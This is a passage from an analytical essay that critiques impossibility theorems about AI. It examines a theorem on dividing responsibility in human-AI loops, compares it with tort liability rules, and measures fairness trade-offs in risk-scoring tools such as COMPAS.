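Peter Eckersley's argument against giving an AI system a single objective draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100. Adding another 1,000 people with a welfare of 10, whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody, seems to make things no worse. Giving all 2,000 people a welfare of 60 then seems to make things better, because the total rises from 110,000 to 120,000 and the inequality disappears. So 2,000 people at 60 are better than 1,000 at 100. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and most people find it hard to believe that this would be best.

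These axioms pass the test of independent support, because philosophers found each step attractive and the conclusion repugnant long before anyone applied them to AI. Eckersley proposes dropping the demand for a definite ranking of all outcomes, so that a system may be uncertain or leave some pairs unranked. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions a similar way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which is to rank one option above another only when everybody does. But the conflict in population ethics matters only for systems whose choices affect how many people will exist, so the designer of a bail score or a hiring tool can ignore it.

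Adding an axiom to a consistent set can make the set inconsistent. Sen pointed out in his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that people who want their axioms to single out one rule have to keep adding axioms until only that rule is left. One more axiom may then exclude that rule too. For example, Sana and colleagues report that Maskin's weaker form of independence can be used to pick out the Borda count uniquely, and Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count badly violates the requirement that near-duplicates shouldn't affect the result. Adding that requirement to Maskin's axioms therefore produces an impossibility theorem. Readers can check a new theorem for this by removing one axiom at a time. If the remaining axioms allow exactly one rule, the theorem shows only that this rule lacks the desirable property that the removed axiom requires.

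## Finding assumptions hidden in the definitions: the accountability theorem

An axiom may sound harmless because readers give its words their everyday meanings, but the proof relies on the paper's definitions, which can make the axiom far more demanding. In *The Accountability Horizon*, for example, Haileleol Tibebu argues that once AI agents in a loop with people become autonomous enough, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility for the results. The paper's axioms sound reasonable and its main proof takes only a few lines, but most of its conclusion comes from the way it defines foresight, autonomy and influence.

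### The debate about responsibility gaps

Tibebu starts from a philosophical debate. In 2004 Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can predict their behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Königs doubted in 2022 that such gaps are a real problem, since existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Tigard proposed in 2021 that we look forward and ask who should put things right. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An arrangement may close one gap and leave another open, as when a company compensates the victim of an accident for which nobody deserves punishment. Tibebu claims to have proved what these philosophers could only argue about.

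### Four axioms about shares

The model contains people and AI agents. An arrow runs from one to another when the output of the first can influence the second. A mixed loop is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point and includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a physician may correct an AI system's diagnosis, and the system may use the correction in its next recommendation.

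The model also sorts everything that could happen into outcome types, such as "the patient dies" and "the patient survives". For each type, three numbers describe an agent:

- its responsibility share r;
- its foresight f, which is the probability of the outcome given the agent's action and what the agent knows at the time;
- its causal effect e, which is the amount by which its action changes the probability of the outcome, compared with a baseline action.

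| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only agents that affect the outcome can be responsible for it | If r > 0, then e > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share can't exceed its foresight | r ≤ f for every agent |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent has a share of some minimum size t | r ≥ t for at least one agent |
| Completeness | All the responsibility goes to somebody | The shares add up to 1 |

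In the theorem, both people and AI agents can hold shares of responsibility. This makes the claimed impossibility stronger, because it would hold even if software could bear responsibility.

### The measure of autonomy

Tibebu defines four kinds of autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1, but the theorem uses only two. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something outside its supervisor's approval. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that would remain if we knew the supervisor's beliefs. (The other two measure how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's and how much of its communication it starts itself.)

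An agent's compound autonomy is its executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy. Suppose an agent acts outside its approval 25 per cent of the time, and knowing the supervisor's beliefs leaves 70 per cent of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs unresolved. Its compound autonomy is then 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem depends on Λ (lambda), the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop.

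The proof also treats executive autonomy as the fraction of an agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from a human-like one. An agent that always decides for itself, but always reaches a decision its supervisor would approve, therefore scores 1 in the proof but 0 by the definition.

### The proof and the hospital example

Let C be the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. The proof has four steps:

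1. Take an outcome type that only the loop's members affect. Tibebu argues that every mixed loop has one. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share of the responsibility for it.
2. No member's foresight of this outcome is greater than 1 − Λ. The argument is that each member would have to predict what the AI agents in the loop will do, and part of their behaviour depends on information that the member lacks.
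3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share is greater than 1 − Λ. The C members can therefore carry at most C(1 − Λ) between them.
4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. This is impossible if C(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the case whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/C.

The paper calls the threshold 1 − 1/C the accountability horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is left over.

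Tibebu applies the theorem to an invented hospital with five physicians and three AI agents. A diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendations, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model, so these three form a mixed loop. The third AI agent allocates resources and exchanges information only with the treatment recommender.

| AI agent | Executive autonomy | Epistemic autonomy | Compound autonomy | In a mixed loop? |
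|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Treatment recommender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | Yes |
| Resource allocator | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 | No |

Λ is 0.175, far below 0.667. The three loop members could carry up to 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, more than twice what completeness requires. Tibebu concludes that legitimate accountability is possible.

This is surprising because the hospital example is a simplified version of the paper's opening case, in which an AI system reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol. Tibebu says that existing frameworks have no satisfactory answer to who is accountable when a patient dies in that case. The paper's other two examples are also governable. A group of trading agents has a Λ of 0.621, just under the threshold for its smallest loop of three. AI systems that draft and summarise policy for elected officials form no loop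 with them. Tibebu gets a case above the threshold only by raising the trading agents' autonomy until Λ reaches 0.7.

### One axiom does most of the work

The proof never uses non-vacuity, as Tibebu acknowledges. Attributability adds nothing either, because the paper also assumes faithfulness, which means that an agent has some foresight of an outcome exactly when it has some effect on that outcome. An agent with no effect therefore has zero foresight, and the foreseeability bound already limits its share to zero. Completeness follows from the paper's definition of a division of responsibility as a probability distribution over agents, since the entries of a probability distribution always add up to one.

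These overlaps invalidate two of the four constructions that Tibebu uses to show the axioms are independent. The construction for attributability contains an agent with a foresight of 0.4 and no effect, which violates faithfulness. The construction for completeness has shares that add up to 0.6, which violates the definition.

Faithfulness is also hard to believe. A nurse who has no part in a patient's treatment may know that 2 per cent of such patients die, and so give death that probability without having any effect on it. A reader can avoid this difficulty by dropping faithfulness and keeping attributability as a real axiom, but the proof still depends mainly on the foreseeability bound.

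### Ordinary accidents fail too

Suppose a lift falls because its designer, its installer and its inspector each cut a corner, and each knew the risk of an accident was 2 per cent. The foreseeability bound limits each of them to 2 per cent of the responsibility, so together they can carry at most 6 per cent, and the other 94 per cent can't go to anyone. The axioms conflict even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The same happens in most cases of rare harm, because people who cause accidents through carelessness seldom expect them to happen.

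The bound also leads to strange comparisons between people. If the patient dies, a surgeon who attempted a desperate operation with a 90 per cent risk of death may carry up to 90 per cent of the responsibility, while a surgeon who arrived drunk for a routine operation and raised the risk of death to 3 per cent may carry at most 3 per cent.

Tibebu defends the bound with the principle that "ought implies can": people are obliged to do only what they are able to do. But the drunk surgeon was able to stay at home, and whether people could have avoided a harm is a separate question from how likely the harm was.

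Tibebu also cites work on proportional liability in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, discusses a rule that makes each defendant pay damages in proportion to the probability, judged after the injury, that the defendant is in fact liable for it. Suppose a chemical from one of three factories has poisoned a river, and the evidence gives the factories probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent of being the source. These add up to 100 per cent because one of the factories must have done it. But the risks that the factories foresaw beforehand don't have to add up to 100 per cent, and each may have been only 2 per cent. Kaye also doesn't generally favour the proportional rule. When only one of several defendants could have caused the injury, Kaye argues that the most likely one should ordinarily pay everything,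 even if the probability is below one half, so the factory with 40 per cent would pay for all the damage.

The lift example also contradicts the second half of the paper's result, that legitimate accountability is always possible below the threshold. Tibebu's proof divides responsibility in proportion to foresight, so three people who each foresaw a 2 per cent risk would each get a third. These shares stay within the foreseeability bound only if everyone's foresight adds up to at least one. The proof assumes that it does, and justifies this with the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a legal test of causation.

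Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a law symposium on causation, explain that under the test a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient to produce the outcome. The test gives a yes or no answer, not a percentage, and it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw. The total of 2.475 in the hospital example is therefore only an upper limit. If the physician and the two AI agents each foresaw a 2 per cent risk of death, they could carry 6 per cent between them, and the axioms would conflict in a system that the accountability paper classifies as governable.

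### Unpredictable agents and predictable outcomes

Step 2 of the proof contains a separate mistake. It concludes that a member who can't predict the AI agents' actions must give the outcome a low probability. But a casino that can't predict individual spins of the roulette wheel can still be nearly certain of making a profit over the year.

The mistake leads to a contradiction. Outcome types cover everything that can happen, so each agent's probabilities for them must add up to one. Suppose the only types are "the patient dies" and "the patient survives". If only the loop's members affect whether the patient dies, then only they affect whether the patient survives, so step 2 applies to both types. With a Λ of 0.8, step 2 limits a physician's probabilities for death and survival to 0.2 each, so they add up to at most 0.4 instead of one.

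With two outcome types of this kind, the contradiction arises whenever Λ is above 0.5. The threshold is never below 0.5, because a mixed loop has at least two members, so Step 2 is false in every two-outcome case the theorem is supposed to cover. When there are more outcome types than loop members, the probabilities might add up to one, but the step is still unproven.

The paper's appendix shows where the error arises. For a single pair of agents, Tibebu limits foresight to the overall probability of the outcome plus an amount that depends on how much the observer's information reveals. If 95 per cent of patients survive and a physician has no insight into the AI agents, this formula allows the physician to give survival a probability of 95 per cent, as it should. The bound for the whole loop leaves out the overall probability, so for a fully autonomous system with a Λ of 1, it requires the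 physician to give survival a probability of zero.

Without step 2, the argument for the threshold fails. The axioms conflict over an outcome exactly when the foresight of the agents who affect it adds up to less than one. Three agents who each foresee a 40 per cent risk can therefore carry the whole responsibility however autonomous they are, but if they each foresee a 2 per cent risk they can't, even if none of them is autonomous.

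### People outside the loop

Step 1 of the proof excludes everyone outside the loop by choosing an outcome that only the members affect. According to the appendix, such an outcome always exists because a change in an outsider's action doesn't alter the equations for the members' behavior. The equations do stay the same, but the outsider's action can change the numbers that go into them, just as turning up a thermostat changes the room's temperature without changing how the thermostat works.

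In the hospital example, the resource allocator is outside the mixed loop but sends information to the treatment recommender, which is inside. If the allocator reports that no intensive-care bed is free, the recommender may propose a different treatment, and the physician may act on it. The allocator can therefore affect the outcome, and attributability gives no reason to exclude it.

The members of a real loop also depend on people who may not appear in the model. A developer chooses an AI agent's training data, and a hospital decides how many minutes a physician has to review each recommendation. The EU AI Act places duties on these parties, which it calls providers and deployers. It assumes that they can bear responsibility, which Tibebu suggests may not hold for highly autonomous systems. But the theorem can't show this, because it rules out anyone outside the loop regardless of what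 they did or knew.

People and agents outside a loop can also take on the responsibility it leaves unassigned. The trading example has ten people and eight AI agents in a densely connected network. When its smallest loop, which has three members, leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned, 15 other people and agents remain. Two of them could take on that tenth between them without breaking any axiom if both influenced the outcome and each foresaw a 5 per cent risk of it.

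### Loop size, weak agents and transparency

The threshold rises with the size of the loop, because each new member adds another allowance of 1 − Λ. It is 0.5 for two members, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Suppose Λ is 0.7. Three members can carry 0.9, which isn't enough. If the company adds a clerk who only passes messages from one member to the next, the four members can carry 1.2, and the system becomes governable. Tibebu therefore advises organisations that want more autonomous agents to avoid small mixed loops.

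In the formula, each additional person adds capacity to bear responsibility. The usual worry is the opposite, which Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as the "problem of many hands": when a decision passes through many people, it is harder for outsiders to find out who contributed what.

Because Λ is the lowest compound autonomy in any mixed loop, a company could also pass the test by adding a trivial system. Suppose a bank has a loop of one trader and two AI agents, and the loop's compound autonomy is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.667. The bank then gives an employee a simple spelling assistant with a compound autonomy of 0.01, which learns from the employee's corrections. They form a mixed loop, so the threshold falls to 0.5, but Λ falls to 0.01. The whole bank is now governable by the paper's test, although the trading has not changed.

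A system with no mixed loop passes the test at any level of autonomy. One such system is an autonomous weapon that sends nothing back to the soldier who launches it. Similar cases made philosophers worry about responsibility gaps.

The paper's conclusion that transparency can't solve the problem without reducing autonomy also follows from its definition of epistemic autonomy. Suppose the AI agents in a loop of three have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, which gives a Λ of 0.72. Engineers then add a display that explains the agents' reasoning to the supervisor. The supervisor's beliefs now reveal more about the agents' beliefs, so epistemic autonomy falls to 0.7 and Λ to 0.63. The agents may behave as before, but the system has dropped below the threshold. Most people would call this a success for transparency, but under the paper's definition it is a reduction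 in autonomy. A regulator who took the conclusion as a reason to give up on transparency rules would be misreading it.

### Tibebu's defence and relaxations

Tibebu expects critics to reject completeness and offers a weaker version, in which the shares only have to add up to some fraction γ (gamma). The same proof then gives a threshold of 1 − γ/C. If γ is 0.9, the threshold for a loop of three is 0.7, and the altered trading system just passes. Tibebu accepts that choosing γ is a value judgement but prefers full allocation, arguing that we can't distinguish a scheme that leaves responsibility unassigned from one that has failed to find the people responsible.

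A patient may die of a disease despite careful treatment, and an inquiry may establish that nobody did anything wrong. Completeness would still require the inquiry to divide the whole responsibility for the death among the staff and their software.

The sources that Tibebu cites to justify completeness don't support dividing a fixed total. Bovens, one of them, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Several actors can be accountable for the same event, each to one or more forums. After a death in a hospital, the physician may have to appear before a disciplinary tribunal, the hospital before a court and the health minister before parliament. The minister's appearance doesn't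 reduce the physician's accountability.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with many hands:

- Corporate accountability: the organisation answers as a single actor.
- Hierarchical accountability: the person at the top answers to the outside world, and superiors question their subordinates internally.
- Collective accountability: any member may have to answer for the whole organisation.
- Individual accountability: each person answers in proportion to what they personally contributed.

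The theorem covers only individual accountability. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate form, because the others may punish people out of proportion to what they did. But a forum can use corporate accountability without first working out which official met which criteria for responsibility. AI systems seem ungovernable because this is hard to work out.

Tibebu also considers two relaxations that involve groups. In the first, the group's total responsibility can't exceed the foresight of its best-informed member plus a bonus for pooling information. Tibebu writes that the conflict survives but starts at a higher threshold. This doesn't follow, because he never specifies the size of the bonus. If Λ is 0.5 in a loop of three, the original axiom allows a total of 1.5. The group version allows only 0.5 plus the bonus, so a small bonus would make the conflict start at a lower threshold.

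The second relaxation comes from traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which treat responsibility as collective from the start. It replaces attributability with the requirement that the group as a whole affected the outcome, and Tibebu says the impossibility then "dissolves entirely". But if the shares still go to individuals, the foreseeability bound still limits each share, and 94 per cent of the responsibility in the lift example would remain unassigned. The conflict disappears only if the group itself can hold a share without that limit, as a company or hospital does when it pays damages.

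### How liability rules avoid the conflict

Courts have long dealt with injuries that have several causes. They use general rules, each of which departs from the theorem's assumptions.

| Rule | Who has to pay | Departure from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Each responsible party may have to pay the victim in full | What the parties may owe the victim can add up to more than the whole |
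| Several (proportionate) liability | Each party pays only its own percentage | Percentages usually reflect comparative fault, and foresight doesn't cap them |
| Vicarious liability | One party pays for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee | The payer need not have foreseen the harm |
| Strict liability | A party pays for harm it caused, even without fault | Foresight doesn't limit the amount |

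Suppose a patient suffers £100,000 of harm, and a court finds the hospital 50 per cent responsible, the developer 30 per cent and the physician 20 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole sum from the hospital, which can then claim £30,000 from the developer and £20,000 from the physician. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* contrasts this with a proportionate system, in which the patient has to claim from each party separately. If the developer is bankrupt, the patient loses £30,000 under the proportionate system, but the other defendants bear that loss under joint and several liability.

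The court's percentages add up to 100 because it compares the parties with one another. Wright and colleagues explain that the comparison usually concerns fault, and sometimes causal contribution if it can be measured. A careless developer and an equally careless physician can each get 50 per cent even if both thought the accident very unlikely. Tibebu's own proportional method works similarly, but the foreseeability bound rules out its results whenever everyone's foresight is low.

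Shares based on causal contribution can also add up to one when the causes interact. Wright and colleagues describe Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez's proposal to calculate such shares with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Suppose a developer's model recommends a harmful drug and two physicians each prescribe it, although either prescription alone would have injured the patient. If we judge each physician by what would have happened without that physician, we clear both, because the other's prescription would still have caused the injury.

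The Shapley method instead adds the three parties one at a time, in every possible order, and notes whose arrival completes the conditions for the injury. The developer completes them in four of the six orders and each physician in one, so the shares are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. Tibebu names Shapley values as a possible way to assign responsibility to groups and leaves this for a later paper. In the form that Ferey and Dehez propose, Shapley values already give each individual a share, with nothing left over.

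Vicarious and strict liability don't depend on how well a supervisor could predict an AI agent. In an economic analysis that Wright and colleagues summarise, Michael Faure argues that vicarious liability gives efficient incentives only if the party that pays can control the wrongdoer or recover the money from it. For a regulator, asking whether a party can do either is more useful than asking how large the loop is. A hospital that can switch off an AI agent, limit its permissions or claim against its developer is a better candidate for liability than one that can do none of these.

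Another proposal in the same symposium, by Julien Jacob and Bruno Lovat, would fix the shares of an operator and its technology supplier before they start working together. The shares would depend on such things as each party's wealth and the cost of taking care. Both parties would know what they might owe and could decide how careful to be, or whether to go ahead at all. Such shares add up to one without anybody having to foresee a particular accident. (Whether current law applies rules of these kinds to AI is a matter for a later section.)

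### What survives

A modest theorem remains after these corrections. If no agent's share may exceed the probability it gave the outcome, and the shares must add up to one, then the probabilities given by all the agents who affected the outcome must add up to at least one. This is correct and follows from one line of arithmetic. The theorem doesn't involve AI, loops or autonomy, and the paper's 3,000 simulated cases, which a later section examines, can't restore its connection to them.

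The modest theorem does show a conflict between two reasonable ideas, limiting each person's responsibility by what they could foresee and allocating all the responsibility for an outcome. Foreseeability is relevant to blame, while full allocation is attractive mainly because victims need compensation. *Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (2021) keeps such notions separate, treating blameworthiness as responsibility for knowingly causing an outcome and liability as responsibility for causing an undesirable one. *The Accountability Horizon* applies both requirements to the same number. A legal system can use two numbers instead, refusing to punish a physician who had no means of knowing that an AI agent's advice was wrong while still making the hospital or the developer pay for the whole injury.

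The practical concern behind the theorem also remains. If AI agents act on information their supervisors lack, the supervisors may be less able to notice a particular error in time, and it may be unfair to blame them for missing it. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the paper suggests data that could help answer it. An auditor could use records of approvals and rejections to measure how often an agent does things its supervisor wouldn't accept, and logs comparing the agent's predictions with the supervisor's to measure how differently the two see the same situation. An auditor who found frequent disagreement would have good reason to ask whether the supervisor can supervise the agent, however many members the loop has.

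## Measuring how large the conflict is in the case at hand

A theorem with a correct proof, acceptable axioms and sensible definitions can still matter little in practice. The fairness theorems are about exact equality, so they establish only that some difference between the groups must exist, and it could be as small as a hundredth of a percentage point. To find out how large the difference has to be, an auditor needs the base rates of the actual groups and some idea of how well the tool predicts.

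### The gap that calibration forces

For a calibrated score, an earlier section derived the equation (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y), where p is a group's base rate, x the average score of its non-reoffenders and y that of its reoffenders. If reoffenders have the same average score y in both groups, the averages for non-reoffenders must differ by:

x₁ − x₂ = (1 − y) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) − p₂/(1 − p₂)]

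The quantity p/(1 − p) is called the odds. These are the results for two pairs of groups when reoffenders average 0.6:

| Base rates | Odds | Average score of non-reoffenders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 1.000 and 0.667 | 0.40 and 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 12% and 10% | 0.136 and 0.111 | 0.055 and 0.044 | 0.01 |

In the first pair, people who will not reoffend score 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other. In the second pair, the gap is one percentage point, which a court might reasonably ignore.

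The second tool also predicts much better, since it gives reoffenders an average score of 0.6 when only about one person in ten reoffends. Its designer can't freely choose where the gap appears. If non-reoffenders averaged 0.05 in both groups instead, reoffenders would average 0.63 in one and 0.55 in the other, a gap of eight points.

A second formula covers both gaps at once. It is a special case of an identity that Matsui Smola and Smola use, and it follows from subtracting one group's calibration equation from the other's:

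p₁ × (gap among reoffenders) + (1 − p₁) × (gap among non-reoffenders) = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − separation)

Separation here means y₂ − x₂, the difference between the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders in the second group. The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps, so at least one gap must be at least as large as the right side. If base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the weighted average gap is ten points for a useless tool, which has a separation of zero, and five points for a tool with a separation of 0.5. A regulator who allows no more than five points for either gap therefore requires a separation of at least 0.5. COMPAS falls far short of that. If we replace each flag, or absence of one, with the corresponding reoffending rate, the separation is below 0.1 for both black and white defendants, so the weighted average gap is more than nine-tenths of the difference in base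 rates.

Some impossibility results include the size of the conflict. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, study the allocation of services to homeless households. One fairness measure compares groups by improvement, which is how much better off a group is than it would be with its least helpful service. Another compares them by regret, which is how much worse off a group is than it would be with its most helpful service. Suppose the choice of service can change a family's chance of leaving homelessness by 30 percentage points but a single adult's by only 10. If an allocation improves both groups' chances by 8 points, regret is 22 points for families and 2 for single adults. Under any allocation, the gap in improvement (families minus single adults) plus the same gap in regret equals 20 points. In records from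 a real homelessness system, the actual allocation favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

### What the approximate theorem adds

The fairness conflict does not disappear as easily as the committee's conflict in an earlier section, which ended once half the members were enough to act. Kleinberg and colleagues show in a second theorem that it persists even if regulators accept nearly equal scores. They let calibration and both balance conditions fail by a relative error of up to ε, so that with ε = 0.05, for example, one group's average may be 5 per cent higher than the other's. If scores meet these looser conditions, either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or reoffenders in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), or both, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

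| Relative error allowed (ε) | f(ε) | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | Base rates within 3 points, or reoffenders average at least 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.105 | Base rates within 10.5 points, or reoffenders average at least 0.895 |
| 5% | 0.32 | Base rates within 32 points, or reoffenders average at least 0.68 |

As the allowed error shrinks to zero, the cases that remain possible in the table approach the exact theorem's two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction.

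At tolerances that a regulator might use, the theorem excludes little. For example, base rates of 50 and 40 per cent satisfy the first alternative unless the allowed error is below about 0.9 per cent. A 5 per cent tolerance may still be hard to meet at those base rates, because the theorem's condition is necessary for a tool to succeed but not sufficient. An auditor will learn more by putting the actual base rates into the two formulas above.

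### Tests from 2021 and 2022

With yes-or-no decisions, a designer can spread the conflict over three measures so that none of them differs by much. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 350 | 280 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 117 | 120 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 150 | 120 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 383 | 480 |
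| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 23.4% | 20.0% |
| False negative rate | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 74.9% | 70.0% |

The two groups are within five points of each other on all three measures. If their predictive values and false negative rates had to be exactly equal, the second group's false positive rate would fall to 15.6 per cent, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates would be nearly eight points.

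In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) searched a grid of possible base rates, error rates and predictive values for combinations that met all three criteria. The number of such combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were more for base rates of 40 and 50 per cent than for 10 and 20 per cent, although both pairs differ by ten points. Chouldechova's identity explains this because it multiplies by the odds, which differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

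Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for what they present as a variation of the impossibility theorem, with overall accuracy in place of predictive value. But a tool can meet this variation's equality conditions exactly. If it misclassifies 20 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group, it classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, whatever the base rates. The formula therefore can't show how much a tolerance reduces the original conflict.

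They then examined five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and American census data. For each combination of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they asked whether some list of people could meet all three criteria within a small margin while 70 per cent of its entries were correct. Such a list was possible for at least one list length in 29 of the 32 combinations. One of the three exceptions was the Ukrainian German exam, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. The difference was slightly larger in a travel-time task, where the rates were 49 per cent for white people and 69 per cent for black people, yet many lists worked. The odds are again a better guide than the difference in rates, since they differ by a factor of 3.9 in the exam and 2.4 in the travel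 task.

The count of 29 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a computer chose the lists with the outcomes already known. The experiment shows that fair lists exist, but not that a model could find them from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is the next step.

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, also from 2022, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues did adjust trained models. Their method sorts scores into bands and moves some people to a neighbouring band, with different probabilities for each group. An optimiser looks for the smallest set of moves that brings three criteria within chosen tolerances: demographic parity, equal error rates and the same outcome rate in each band. The table gives the average gaps on data not used for the adjustment, in two comparisons with other methods.

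| Largest gap in any score band | First test, before | First test, after | Second test, before | Second test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each group in the band | 1.2 points | 0.9 | 2.1 points | 1.1 |
| Same share, among people with the same outcome | 2.7 points | 1.7 | 3.3 points | 1.4 |
| Outcome rate within the band | 10.9 points | 9.9 | 14.7 points | 15.5 |

The adjusted models ranked people almost exactly as well as before, so the improvement in the first two rows came with little loss of accuracy. But the outcome rates still differed by 10 to 15 points, and in the second test that gap grew slightly. The small numbers in the first two rows can also understate the total difference between groups, because each refers to a single band. A group with one point more of its members in each of the ten highest bands has ten points more above the threshold where those bands begin.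 The optimiser was set to cut each original gap by at least half, but the models mostly missed that target on new data.

A 2021 study by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani often appears beside these two, but it used only one fairness criterion, so it can't show whether several criteria conflict. As Bell and colleagues describe it, the study equalised false negative rates in four public-policy problems without lowering the predictive value of the resulting lists. This is evidence that meeting one fairness criterion need not reduce accuracy much.

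### Exact combinations and the price of information

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examine which of seven common fairness definitions for yes-or-no decisions can hold exactly at the same time. They count a combination as possible only if the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions can still vary under it, over a range of different base rates. This excludes perfect predictors and other trivial cases. They find twelve combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which none of the remaining definitions can be added.

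A designer can therefore satisfy more than one fairness criterion exactly, even when it is impossible to satisfy them all. Miconi had already noted that false negative rates and predictive values can both be equal across groups. The ratio of false negatives to false positives, another of the seven definitions, must then be equal too. Defrance and De Bie warn that, for some base rates, satisfying a combination that is possible in principle severely limits how well the tool can perform for one of the groups.

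Matsui Smola and Smola calculate a price for a different conflict, between demographic parity and equal error rates. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is:

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates) ≤ (gap in flag rates) + (larger gap in true or false positive rates)

The first bracket measures how informative the decisions are. It is zero if a tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and in both groups the tool flags 70 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of non-reoffenders. The left side is 0.5 × 0.1, or five points. The tool flags 45 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so the gap in flag rates is exactly what the bound requires.

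Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a designer can reach the bound at lower levels of information by making some decisions without looking at the score. To reduce the gap in flag rates from five points to two, the tool could leave a random 60 per cent of people unflagged, whatever their scores. It would then flag 28 per cent of reoffenders and 8 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group. Few courts would want this change, because the tool would miss 72 per cent of reoffenders instead of 30 per cent.

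The bound also shows when a gap is larger than this conflict requires. The gap in flag rates for COMPAS was 24 points and the larger error-rate gap was 21, a total of 45. For decisions as informative as COMPAS's, the lowest total the bound allows is under four points. A court that cared only about flag rates and error rates could therefore ask for much smaller gaps, but it would have to give up calibration or predictive parity, which the bound doesn't cover.

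In experiments on COMPAS and two sets of American income data, Matsui Smola and Smola computed the most informative decisions available at each level of unfairness. Requiring exactly equal error rates did not make decisions about the harder-to-predict group less informative in any of the 30 combinations of a dataset and a random split. Allowing unequal error rates added information only about the easier-to-predict group. For these data, the practical question was whether to give up accuracy for the easier-to-predict group that could not be achieved for the other group.

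### The tolerance is a moral choice

The impossibility can still matter in practice when the difference between groups is only five points. If 100,000 people in one group will not reoffend, five extra points on their false positive rate means 5,000 more people wrongly flagged. Each may lose a job, a loan or several months of freedom. Someone has to justify those extra errors to them, and a computer search that found many solutions within the tolerance doesn't do that. Bell and colleagues accept part of this point, and advise practitioners to settle the margin in advance with the people concerned and with experts on the subject.

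The unit matters as much as the number. With the same travel-time base rates, suppose a short list includes 6.5 per cent of the people with the outcome in each group and is right 70 per cent of the time. It wrongly includes 6.2 per cent of black people without the outcome and 2.6 per cent of white people without it. The difference is 3.6 points, so the list passes a five-point test, yet a black person without the outcome is 2.4 times as likely to be on it as a white person without the outcome. Short lists easily pass tests set in percentage points because they include so few people.

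An auditor also has to be able to measure the gap. If the false positive rate is about 20 per cent and the test data include 1,000 non-reoffenders from each group, chance alone can produce a difference of 3.5 points between the groups' rates. With only 100 from each group, it can produce a difference of 11 points, so the auditor cannot reliably check a five-point limit and a tool may pass or fail by luck.

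This does not mean the tolerance should be zero, because exact equality also harms some people, as Long's caving example showed. They too can ask for a justification. A regulator can use the formulas to compare how many people each tolerance would harm, but must decide separately how serious each kind of harm is.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

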